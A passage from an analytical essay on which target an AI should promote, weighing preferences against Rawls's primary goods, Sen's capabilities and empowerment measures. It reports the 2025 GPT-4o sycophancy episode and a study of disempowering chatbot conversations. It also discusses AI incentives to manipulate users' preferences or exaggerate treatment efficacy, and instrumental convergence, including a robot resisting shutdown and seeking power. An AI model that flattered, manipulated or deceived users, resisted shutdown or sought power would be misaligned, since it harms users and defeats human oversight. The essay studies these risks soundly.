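Perhaps the best reply is to settle fair shares first and then let each person use her share as she prefers. If Ana and Louis each get ten hours of an AI's work, Louis can spend all of his on tracking down claret, and Ana has no complaint. This works for things an AI can divide, but not for a law on working hours. It also concedes something to the case for all-purpose means, because it measures shares in resources rather than satisfaction.

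Someone still has to explain why the wheelchair user should get a larger share and the claret drinker should not. Dworkin asked whether people identify with their expensive preference or would rather be free of it. G. A. Cohen, another political philosopher, objected that a person can be glad to have a taste and still regret that it happens to cost so much. One way to avoid this dispute is to list things that everybody needs, such as being able to get around. But such a list is already the start of a theory of the good life, though far from a full one.

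### Hostile preferences

People's preferences are often about other people, and some of these preferences are malicious or domineering.

- Some people want others to be worse off, or to live differently.
- A rule that counts every preference counts these too.
- If enough people share a hostile preference, it can outweigh everything its targets stand to lose.
- So an AI that follows the aggregate will sometimes harm people because others dislike them.

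If 90 people would each gain 1 point from a ban on a minority's form of worship, and the 10 members of the minority would each lose 8, the ban wins 90 to 80.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly against aligning AI to aggregated preferences because human preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, even when they are coherent and locally accepted. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and they count well over two billion adults in countries where surveys find that majorities reject homosexuality. An AI faithful to local values would have to go along with these views, since it would no longer be following preferences if it overruled them. They see no neutral position between these two options and conclude that developers should openly set limits that no preference can override.

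Their evidence varies in quality. They note that about nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get jobs through personal connections, but believing that a practice is common is different from wanting it. It is stronger evidence that fewer than half of the people surveyed in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. The two billion presumably include many people who disagree with the majority in their country. And 30% would lose a worldwide vote on physical punishment, though the result could be different for an AI that adapted to each country. Surveys of adults also leave out children, who have much more at stake. Some of these cases are therefore failures to count everyone affected. But the ban on worship would pass even with everyone counted, so the objection still stands.

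The usual reply, which Dworkin defended, is to count only people's personal preferences, about what they get or do themselves, and to exclude their external preferences, about what others get or do. Without the majority's external preferences, nobody gains from the ban, so the aggregated preferences no longer support it. Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice.

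Dworkin's filter removes many preferences, including a parent's concern for her child and a feminist's wish to uphold equality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such concern for others is part of what some people value. Harsanyi's filter keeps both preferences, but designers then have to decide which attitudes are antisocial, and people disagree about some of them, such as the wish to see tax cheats suffer. People could also easily get around Dworkin's filter by presenting a preference about others as a personal one. The 90 could say that they only want to live on a street where they don't hear another religion's prayers.

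These filters do not depend on a theory of the good in quite the same way as the filters for adapted preferences. Dworkin's filter rests on the principle that what a person gets should not depend on how much others approve of her. People with very different ideas of a good life could accept this view about justice. Harsanyi's filter requires a more controversial view about which motives deserve to count.

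Developers would also have to collect different data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI that can write copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. That would be little evidence of whether they think, all things considered, that the AI ought to do it. Annotators who judge whether a response is harmful aren't reporting either kind of preference. To apply a filter, developers would need to know which question each person was answering.

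### When the AI changes what people want

The other objections take people's preferences as given. But an AI that talks to someone every day can influence what she wants.

- What people want depends partly on what an AI tells them and shows them.
- An AI can raise its score by giving people what they want, or by getting them to want what is easy to provide.
- A target of satisfied preferences does not rule out the second method.
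- So an AI that pursues this target has an incentive to manipulate people.

Suppose Ben scores the money offer at 18 and the time offer at 22, and an AI can get him only the money offer. It has achieved 82% of his best available score. If it then persuades him that a unit of time is worth only a unit of money, the money offer becomes his favourite and the figure rises to 100%, even though he has the same amount of money and free time as before.

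Training an AI on people's approval can favour flattery even if the AI doesn't plan it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

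Several changes arrived together, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, and OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. The episode does show that users' approval failed as a safety check, since OpenAI went ahead because of it. OpenAI still aimed to give users what they want. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

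Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition doesn't cover how many options she has. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, for example when an AI confirms a delusion or a user hands over a moral decision. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

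Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, but still above 1 in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues found fewer signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted. The true rates of harm are probably higher, because people may not return to tell a chatbot about their regrets.

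To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for conversations of this kind with the average for the whole set.

| | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
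| Inauthentic value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Below average |

The two below-average results are not surprising, since the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's regret. More worryingly, people who had apparently come to believe something false were more likely than average to approve of the conversation. However, the ratings cover whole conversations from people who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The study therefore shows that approval ratings are a poor way to detect disempowerment, but it doesn't establish that people prefer to be disempowered.

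Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would push an AI in this direction. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing higher-scoring responses did not much change the share of disempowering ones. However, the prompts were deliberately difficult, and selecting among finished responses is a weaker form of optimization than training an AI on the scores.

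One reply to the objection is to score outcomes by the preferences Ben had before the AI spoke to him. The money offer would then be worth 18 whatever he later thought, so the AI would gain nothing by changing his mind. But it would also ignore changes that he welcomes. If Ben learned to play the cello and now wanted free time to practise, the AI would still act on the preferences he had before he learned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that nobody has found an obvious way to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. Asking Ben whether he approves of the change isn't enough, because successful manipulation could produce his approval too. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs, for instance, went on believing them.

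An index of all-purpose means partly avoids this problem. Ben's money and free time are the same whatever he wants, so an AI that promotes them cannot raise its score by changing his tastes alone and has less reason to try. But it can still raise its score by talking him into the money offer, so it has just as much reason to influence what he does.

### How far informed preferences can go

Many of these failures involve a false belief or momentary approval, so an AI that promoted informed preferences could in principle avoid them. Sharma and colleagues measure disempowerment partly by the person's own values, so their results are compatible with preferences being the right target, but count against using thumbs-up ratings to learn those preferences. Kazeev and Phan accept that it would be an improvement to ask people what they would want if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, but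 object that the answers would still depend on people's other assumptions.

Rewarding an AI for outcomes instead of approval would not remove its incentive to deceive. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a medical AI whose developers reward it for patients' health. Patients follow a treatment more faithfully when they are overconfident in it, so the AI could learn to exaggerate how well the treatment works.

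Designers may need a theory of the good even to correct somebody's information. The size of Ben's pension is a fact, whatever anyone thinks about how to live, but Ben can't take in every relevant fact, so someone has to select them and decide how vividly to present them. A table of pension payments and a film about lonely old people could both be accurate and still sway him by very different amounts. To reduce this influence, designers could have the AI correct only the beliefs that Ben's choice depends on and answer whatever else he asks. But he would then miss anything important that he didn't think to ask about.

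The designers make a larger assumption if their filter also requires preferences to be rational. Ben might know exactly how small his pension will be and still want the time offer, because he cares more about this year with his father than about being comfortable at 75. If the designers assume that a rational person gives every year of his life equal weight, they will overrule him. That assumption is a view about how to live, and a thoughtful person could reject it. If the designers drop it, they have to accept that some well-informed people will make choices that look bad for them.

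The designers of an index must also make judgements like these when they choose its goods and weights. If they publish those choices, people can inspect them, but it is hard to tell from filtered preferences what judgements went into the filter.

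## Primary goods, capabilities and how to weight them

The most developed case for an index of all-purpose means comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked how citizens who disagree about how to live could agree on what they owe each other. They need a shared way to tell who is better off, and he argued that they should compare their shares of what he called primary goods. He revised the argument in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982).

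### Rawls's argument for primary goods

Rawls began with a "thin theory of the good". A full theory would rank ways of life, for example by placing prayer above making money. On the thin theory, a person's good is the success of whatever rational plan she has for her life. Rawls could then ask what people need to form and carry out such plans, without deciding which plans are best. His list has five parts:

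- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and freedom of association
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities to choose from
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need in order to have a lively sense of their own worth

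In 1982 Rawls derived his list of primary goods from a view of citizens as free and equal people with two overriding interests: being able to understand and follow fair terms of cooperation, and being able to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He did not think a survey of people's aims could justify the list, since people may have few final aims in common. Freedom of conscience is on the list because people need it to work out how to live and to change their minds. This view of citizens is more controversial than the idea that money is useful to nearly everybody. Someone whose tradition discourages revising one's beliefs has a reason to reject this view.

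Citizens also have to be able to check the measure. They can find out whether the law protects freedom of worship and can at least roughly compare incomes. They can't check in the same way whether a devout woman is getting more out of life than a man who wants to be rich, and Rawls saw no prospect of practical agreement on how to compare the two. Citizens who measure their claims in primary goods can decide who should get what without first agreeing on whose life is better.

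In return, people must take responsibility for their aims. Rawls described a division of labour in which society guarantees everyone a fair share of primary goods, and individuals adjust their plans to the share they can expect. This is why he gave nothing extra to people with expensive tastes, and why wanting something badly gives nobody a claim to it. Rawls compared this with religious toleration, where a person's fervent opposition to another faith carries no weight. An AI that adds up people's preferences would count that opposition.

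Rawls meant primary goods to settle questions about society's main institutions and did not recommend them for every comparison between people. He noted that we give people birthday presents we know they want, and that doctors consider what their patients need to get well. An assistant that plans Ben's own week is much like a friend choosing a present, so Rawls's argument gives it little reason to ignore how much Ben values free time. An AI that helps a government allocate housing or write a law on working hours is dealing with questions much closer to the ones Rawls meant primary goods to settle.

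### The difference principle and its use for AI

Rawls needed an index mainly for his difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The least advantaged are the people with the lowest index of primary goods over a whole life. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over the difference principle.

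Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AI systems. These systems now help decide who gets bail, welfare payments and mortgages, so he argues that they have become part of the institutions that Rawls's principles govern. He concludes that the organisations deploying them owe the public a justification that people with different moral beliefs could accept. He also argues that a right to privacy may now belong among the basic liberties, and that fair equality of opportunity requires more than treating all applicants by the same rule, because a just society would also try to counteract the disadvantages people were born with.

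On Gabriel's reading, the difference principle requires an AI system to make the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would. Suppose that under the current way of assessing loans, the worst-off applicants score 4 on an index of primary goods and the average applicant scores 10. One AI design would raise these scores to 5 and 14, and another to 7 and 12. Both improve on the current system, but only the second meets the requirement. Gabriel doesn't think a government can just deploy the first design and compensate people through taxes, since a badly designed system may damage their self-respect in ways that money does not repair.

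One objection is that the principle ignores how much other people lose. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, imagines medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. The principle seems to require them. It would also rank a third loan design that left the worst-off at 7.1 and the average applicant at 8 above the one that achieves 7 and 12. Rawls expected such cases not to arise in practice, because measures that benefit the better-off usually help the worst-off too. Arrow doubted this, and pointed out that a government can easily cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. A designer who shares his worry can keep primary goods as the measure and choose a less extreme rule for distributing them.

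The loan example also assumes that someone has calculated the index. Gabriel mentions income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect but does not propose weights for them. If one design gave poor applicants larger loans and the other treated them with more respect, the difference principle alone could not determine which was better for them.

### Converting goods into opportunities

Even a perfectly weighted index of primary goods could miss what Sen pointed out in his objection, that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He introduced the concept of capability in his 1979 lectures on the question "Equality of What?", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*.

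Suppose Ben and Dina have the same rights and opportunities and an income of 20 units each. Ben spends 2 units on bus fares to get to work, the shops and his friends. Dina uses a wheelchair and the buses have steps, so she has to spend 10 units on taxis to make the same journeys. Ben has 18 units left for everything else and Dina has 10, but an index of primary goods rates them as equally well off.

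Measuring satisfaction may not reveal the problem either. If Dina has a sunny temperament, she could be as satisfied as Ben, and an AI that tried to equalise satisfaction would leave things as they are. In Sen's view, she has a claim to help because she finds it much harder to get around, whatever her mood. He called it a kind of fetishism to judge people's advantage by the goods they have instead of by what those goods do for them. He thought the problem extended beyond disability, since people's needs also vary with climate, working conditions and even body size.

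A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, and a functioning is something she actually does or is. Somebody who is fasting and somebody who is starving both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use this standard example to explain why it isn't enough to measure what people end up doing. They also describe three types of "conversion factor" that help people turn a possibility on paper into a real one: personal (such as being able to read), social (such as norms about whether girls should stay at school) and environmental. A bicycle greatly expands what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but is of little use in a desert.

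The best policy can depend on why Dina gets so little travel for her money. An AI that responded only to the cost of her travel could transfer 4 units of income from Ben to her, which would leave them both with 14 units after their journeys. But if the city could put ramps on its buses for 4 units, and Ben and Dina split the cost, each would have 18 units, spend 2 on fares and have 16 left. For an AI that promoted only primary goods, there would be no inequality to correct, and it might well reject the ramps as a waste of money.

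### Which capabilities count

There are countless things that people can do or be, and most of them don't matter for justice. Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes forming a conception of the good
- affiliation with other people
- living with concern for other species
- play
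- control over one's political and material environment

She thinks that a life lacking any one of these falls short of human dignity, and that governments should bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each. Ratti and Graves observe that it is unclear where the minimum lies.

Sen refused to endorse a fixed list because he thought that which capabilities matter, and how much, depends on the purpose of the comparison and on the society. He wanted people to decide this through public discussion. For an AI developer, Nussbaum's list has the advantage that it exists before the system goes into use and anyone can inspect it. But it contains a fairly rich view of a good life, and people who see no value in play or in other species might object to an AI that promotes them. Sen's position avoids imposing that view, but somebody still has to organise the discussion and decide when it has finished.

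Nussbaum's minimum levels reduce the need for weights but do not remove it. If the same money could bring either 100 people up to the minimum for bodily health or 100 children up to the minimum for thought and imagination, her list of capabilities does not determine which to fund. Nussbaum treats failing either group as an injustice, but an AI advising on the budget still has to make a recommendation.

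Rawls conceded a lot to Sen. In the 1982 essay he put special medical needs aside and assumed that everyone's abilities fall within a normal range. He hoped that legislators could decide how much to spend on ordinary illness once they knew how common it was, and that the solution might then extend to harder cases. He admitted that if this failed even for ordinary illness, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned. In a footnote he suggested that Sen's capabilities could be an "essential complement" to primary goods.

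However, Rawls's demand for a measure that citizens can check remains a good reason to be cautious about capabilities. Dina can easily compare her income with Ben's. To measure what she can do, somebody has to estimate what would happen if she applied for a job across town or wanted to visit friends at night. An AI could perhaps make millions of these estimates with little effort, but that only helps if people like Dina can find out when the estimates are wrong.

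### Capabilities in AI ethics

In 2024, Alex London and Hoda Heidari used capabilities to define what it means for an AI system to benefit or assist someone. On their account, the system should increase her ability to pursue her own life plans and well-being while upholding her fundamental rights. They contrast this with failures such as paternalism, deception and domination. For example, an AI that moved Dina to a flat beside her office without asking would make it easier for her to get to work but take a decision about her life away from her.

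This standard requires an AI to understand people's lives in some depth. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) criticize London and Heidari's account for this requirement, and add that the list of fundamental capabilities it needs is hard to compile.

Ratti and Graves propose a more immediate use, auditing medical AI. They propose that a tool is ethically controversial if it harms central capabilities, and that auditors should look for such harm by examining conversion factors. Say a hospital offers an app that detects skin cancer from photographs. An auditor who tested only the app's accuracy would miss that it expands the capability for bodily health only for people who own a decent phone and can reach a clinic that will treat them.

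An audit like this can find a harm without assigning any weights. But a hospital choosing between an app that is better for patients' health and one that leaves them more in control needs to know how much weight to give health and control.

### The index problem

Arrow noticed that Rawls could not account for people's different needs without making his index harder to construct. In 1973 a person with haemophilia needed about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as everyone else. Equal incomes would leave him worse off, so Arrow thought that consistency required Rawls to add health to the list of primary goods. But then someone has to decide how much wealth makes up for a given loss of health, and people will answer differently. Arrow wrote that with more than one primary good, combining them is in principle as difficult as comparing different people's satisfaction,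 which primary goods were supposed to make unnecessary.

Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, complains that Rawls glosses over choices between goods, such as more opportunity or more wealth, by telling people to rely on intuition. Rawls thought that the weights should reflect citizens' overriding interests and that societies could work out the details later. In the meantime, he often applied the difference principle to income and wealth alone. He recognised that in this form the principle could not settle whether a society should choose private ownership or democratic socialism, because the answer depends on how much power and self-respect count compared with money. This is a large gap in a theory of justice, and an AI that tracked only income would have the same gap.

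### Why no index can do everything

Better information about people would not completely solve the problem. Ben still scores a bundle of goods as money plus three times free time, while his colleague Ann scores it as three times money plus free time. In the four situations that follow, (8, 2) means 8 units of money and 2 of free time.

| Situation | Bundle | The person's own score |
|---|---|---|
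| Ann with more money | (8, 2) | 3 × 8 + 2 = 26 |
| Ann with more time | (2, 8) | 3 × 2 + 8 = 14 |
| Ben with more money | (9, 3) | 9 + 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Ben with more time | (1, 7) | 1 + 3 × 7 = 22 |

An index should give each of these situations a number, so that an AI can tell which people are better off and which changes would help them. Two conditions seem reasonable. A person should be better off with whichever of two bundles she prefers. Anybody with more of both goods should also be better off than anybody with less of both. Together these conditions imply the following.

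1. Ben with (9, 3) is better off than Ann with (8, 2), because he has more of both goods.
2. Ann with (8, 2) is better off than Ann with (2, 8), because she prefers it.
3. Ann with (2, 8) is better off than Ben with (1, 7), because she has more of both goods.
4. Ben with (1, 7) is better off than Ben with (9, 3), because he prefers it.

The chain starts and ends with Ben holding (9, 3), so his index value would have to be greater than itself. Therefore no index can meet both conditions. The proof doesn't assume that the index adds the goods up, or even that it uses the same weights for Ann and Ben.

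More examples are easy to construct. Starting from (1, 7), giving up 5 units of time for 7 of money leads to (8, 2). Ann would accept this trade and Ben would refuse it. Adding one unit of each good to both bundles gives (2, 8) and (9, 3), which complete the cycle. We can construct a similar example whenever two people disagree about a trade, as long as the amounts can be small enough. The conflict disappears only if everyone would accept and refuse the same trades.

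The same proof works if the two goods are capabilities, such as mobility and education, and the second condition is then harder to give up. Dina could have slightly more money and free time than Ben and still be able to do less, which casts doubt on the idea that a person with more of every good must be better off. But it seems more reasonable to say that someone who is able to do more in every respect is better off.

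The conflict can also lead an AI to overrule everyone it serves. Suppose it has to choose between two policies.

| | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | (8, 2) | (1, 7) |
| Policy Y | (2, 8) | (9, 3) |

Ann and Ben both prefer X. But under Y, each gets the bundle the other would get under X, plus one more unit of both goods. With equal weights, X gives Ann and Ben index scores of 10 and 8, while Y gives them 10 and 12. If the AI treats people alike and its index rises with both goods, it will choose Y whatever weights it uses, and whether it adds up everyone's scores or gives priority to the worst-off.

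Y has the advantage of providing more in total. If Ann and Ben could swap bundles, she would have (9, 3) and he would have (2, 8), and both would be better off by their own standards than under X. An AI using an index should therefore let people trade wherever it can. But Ben can't give Ann his spare health or his right to vote, and their employer may not let them exchange hours. In those cases, an AI that chose Y would be denying them X, which they both prefer.

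The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the difference principle can conflict with unanimous preferences even when income is the only good it counts. Rawls acknowledged this in his 1982 essay but did not consider it serious, because satisfying preferences had only a minor role in his theory. That position is consistent for someone designing a constitution, but it is harder to defend in the case of an AI whose purpose is to help Ann and Ben, since neither gains anything from being overruled.

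### Ways out of the conflict

#### Putting liberties first

Rawls gave basic liberties absolute priority over income and the other goods. Arrow calls this a *lexicographical* ordering. Income matters only between options that are equal in liberty, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only if the first letters are the same. An AI that followed this rule would not ban a minority's worship however much the majority gained from the ban. Rawls also wanted all citizens to have the same basic liberties. If they do, nobody needs an index of liberties to find the worst-off.

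This works well for protecting things that people should never have to trade, but badly for money and free time. An index that puts money first would rank 1.01 units of money and no free time above 1 unit of money and 7 of free time, which both Ann and Ben would find absurd. It would also rank (9, 3) above (1, 7) for Ben, so the four situations still conflict.

It may be hard to construct an index that fits Rawls's theory without something this extreme. The economist Charles Plott published an impossibility result about the theory in 1978. Another economist, Douglas Blair, later used voting theory to work out which indices are compatible with Rawls's argument, and found only simple, unattractive ones that give different goods radically different importance. A parallel with Arrow's theorem helps explain why. Each good can be treated as a voter that ranks bundles by how much of it they contain.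 If the index may use only these rankings, and not the size of the differences, Arrow's conditions make one good a dictator. An index with numerical weights avoids this by using the amounts, but then someone has to justify the weights.

#### Ranking only the clear cases

Another approach is to leave some comparisons unanswered. Gibbard's *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, in which some prospects are neither better nor worse than others. Sen's "intersection approach" uses a range of weights for the index, like the range used earlier for Ben's preferences, and ranks one bundle above another only if every reasonable set of weights does. If those weights run from Ann's to Ben's, it leaves (1, 7) and (9, 3) unranked.

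This is more honest than inventing a precise weight, but it can still conflict with preferences that everyone shares. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, showed that the intersection approach does not resolve the "indexing impasse", their term for the conflict between an index of primary goods and unanimous preferences. With Ann and Ben's two policies, every set of weights ranks (9, 3) above (8, 2) and (2, 8) above (1, 7), so the AI still has grounds to choose Y against their wishes. To avoid this, it would have to stop ranking a person with more of everything above a person with less, and it would then have trouble identifying who is worst off.

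#### Basing the weights on preferences

In 2007 the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued that an index can respect each person's preferences and keep part of the condition about having more. In one version, we find the bundle with equal amounts of money and time that a person would consider exactly as good as what she has, and her index is the amount of each. Ann scores (8, 2) at 26, and she would give (6.5, 6.5) the same score, so her index is 6.5. The index doesn't depend on the scale of her scores, so the method avoids having to put Ann's and Ben's satisfaction on a common scale.

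| Situation | Equally good bundle of money and time | Equally good amount of money alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ann with (8, 2) | 6.5 of each | 8.7 |
| Ann with (2, 8) | 3.5 of each | 4.7 |
| Ben with (1, 7) | 5.5 of each | 22 |
| Ben with (9, 3) | 4.5 of each | 18 |

Both columns agree with each person's own ranking, so an AI that used either of them would choose X over Y. But Ben can have more of both goods than Ann and still count as worse off, as he does in the first column when he has (9, 3) and she has (8, 2). The condition about having more holds only in a limited form. If two people each have as much money as time, the one with more of both is always better off.

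The method also shifts the choice of weights to the standard of comparison, which someone has to choose and which can decide who gets priority. Under X, Ben is worse off than Ann if the AI uses equal bundles (5.5 against 6.5), but Ann is worse off if it uses money alone (8.7 against 22). The AI would also have to learn people's preferences again, including those that have adapted to deprivation. Offering education to someone like Mira, who has given up on it, would add little to her score on the index.

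#### Letting people vote on the weights

A population could instead choose common weights democratically. If there are only two goods and each voter prefers weights closer to her own, the middle voter's weight beats every alternative in a majority vote. For example, if Ann wants a unit of time to count as a third of a unit of money, Ben wants it to count as three units, and a third voter wants the two to count equally, equal weights would win. With three or more goods, majorities can prefer one set of weights to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so the voters may need a rule for settling on one set.

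Ben would then get the money offer, which he ranks lower, but he would have had a say in the rule and could campaign to change it. For a law on working hours, that is about as much as he could expect from any shared decision. But having had a say in the rule gives the AI much less reason to overrule him about how he spends his own time.

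## Measuring a person's options without knowing their goals

An index of goods needs weights because money, free time and health are useful for different things. Some AI researchers have tried to avoid the weights by measuring a person's influence over what happens next, which all of these goods increase. If control over the future helps with nearly any goal, an AI could expand people's control without learning their goals or deciding how much money an hour of free time is worth.

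### Why most goals share the same means

The idea began as a warning about AI systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have certain tendencies whatever their design, unless their designers take steps against them. In Omohundro's example, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on, because it can't win games when it is off. It will also try to acquire resources that would help it win more. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents whose final goals differ widely will pursue the same intermediate goals.

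If instrumental convergence holds for agents in general, it should also hold for people, and it would then support an index of all-purpose means. Rawls justified his list of primary goods by a view of citizens and their interests, but instrumental convergence depends only on how goals relate to the world, so researchers can test it mathematically.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) measures options without knowing goals, for agents that move step by step between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the agent's gain from being there. Suppose a corridor forks. The left branch leads to a cellar whose door locks behind the agent, and the right branch leads to a landing, from which the agent can settle in either the attic or the study. Say the three rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and only the room where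 the agent ends up matters. The cellar is worth most in two of the six possible orders, so going left is best in those two and going right is best in the other four.

The proof generalises this count. For any reward function that makes going left strictly better, swapping the cellar's reward with the attic's gives another that makes going right strictly better. So across all the ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states, going right is best at least as often as going left. The same reasoning applies to being switched off, which usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on leaves many others open. Turner and colleagues' example is the video game Pac-Man, in which most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

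They also define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's power is 1/2 in the cellar and 2/3 on the landing, which is the expected value of the better of two random draws. These values depend on the range of goals. If the only goal considered is being in the cellar, the agent has the most power there.

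The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must observe its situation fully and act optimally. The larger set of outcomes must contain an exact copy of the smaller one, as the two upstairs rooms contain a copy of the cellar. In the version that applies most widely, the agent also cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose goals that way. Turner and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

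More power is not always more useful either. In one of their examples, one action leads to a position that can reach three final states, and another leads to a position that can reach only two of those three. The first position has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a longer route for the rest. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the thesis for agents with randomly selected desires. He found biases towards particular kinds of choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires. These biases are much weaker than a rule that more control always helps.

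### Cannell's argument that an AI need only empower us

An AI that seeks control for itself is dangerous. In the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposed building one that seeks the same control for people, which he argued might be what they need.

1. More control over the future helps a person achieve nearly any long-term goal.
2. Powerful AI systems will be able to estimate control well enough to plan by it.
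3. These systems will also learn to model other people and what they can do.
4. So developers can turn a selfish AI into an altruistic one by changing whose control it tries to increase.
5. So a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of people's values. It only needs to empower them.

Control plausibly helps with nearly any goal, and Turner and colleagues' theorem gives this claim some support. But control is useful because people eventually use it. Someone on the landing still has to choose between the attic and the study, and having more power doesn't help her decide. If Ben spends his savings on a month with his father, he has less control afterwards. Commenters on the post objected that an AI devoted to giving Ben control would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. One gave examples of people who give up options on purpose, such as tourists in a deep-sea submarine and protesters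 who have themselves tied to a tree.

Cannell replied that many such cases exchange one kind of control for another, since a submarine trip leaves the tourist with knowledge and a good story. He conceded that this isn't true of an expensive meal eaten alone at home, and that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, which is why his title says "almost". For the short-term part, he suggested using learned human values. This is a large concession, because the AI then still needs value learning, and someone has to decide where the short term ends. The AI will be short-sighted if the cutoff is too early, and Ben will never get his month off if it is too late.

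Long-term goals also differ. One commenter pointed out that the values furthest from empowerment determine what kind of future people build. Cannell thinks these values are also the most likely to change, so an AI that locked in today's version could do great damage. This is a good reason to keep options open for people who may change their minds, but a weaker reason to ignore what they want now, particularly when they have thought about it for years.

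The claim about estimating control is harder to assess. Cannell points to simple simulated worlds, where agents that maximise approximations of their own control learn to use keys and escape predators. However, a measure that is good enough to guide learning may fail when a powerful system maximises it. Cannell replies that a bad approximation would hamper a selfish AI just as much. But developers would probably notice if an AI misjudged its own control, because it would fail at its own tasks. An AI that misjudged Ben's control could harm him while still performing those tasks well.

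An advanced AI will almost certainly model people, as Cannell assumes, since it couldn't predict much otherwise. But it might still lack a precise concept of empowering them. One commenter said he had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to "empower" a pet turtle, and he expected an AI's concept, learned from everyday examples, to be just as unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

Even if developers can switch the AI's target from its own control to Ben's, they still have to define who Ben is. An AI could spend Monday earning money for him, or it could spend Monday making him more power-hungry so that he earned more himself from Tuesday on. Cannell answers that earning the money would be easier for a very capable AI. He accepts that the AI would eventually aim to change people's minds if their minds became the limit on their control, and he expects such changes to be in their long-term interest.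 This expectation depends on the claim that control serves nearly any goal, so it won't reassure anyone who doubts that claim. The switch would also be hard to verify. Cannell says selfish and altruistic systems would behave very similarly at first, because both would need resources.

### Counting options in bits

Cannell took his measure of control from biology-inspired robotics. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure that would explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money. Their answer was that each gains more options. But a simple count of available actions would be misleading, since some actions have the same effect and others have unpredictable effects. They therefore treated an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor readings as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

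empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions A, of I(A; S)

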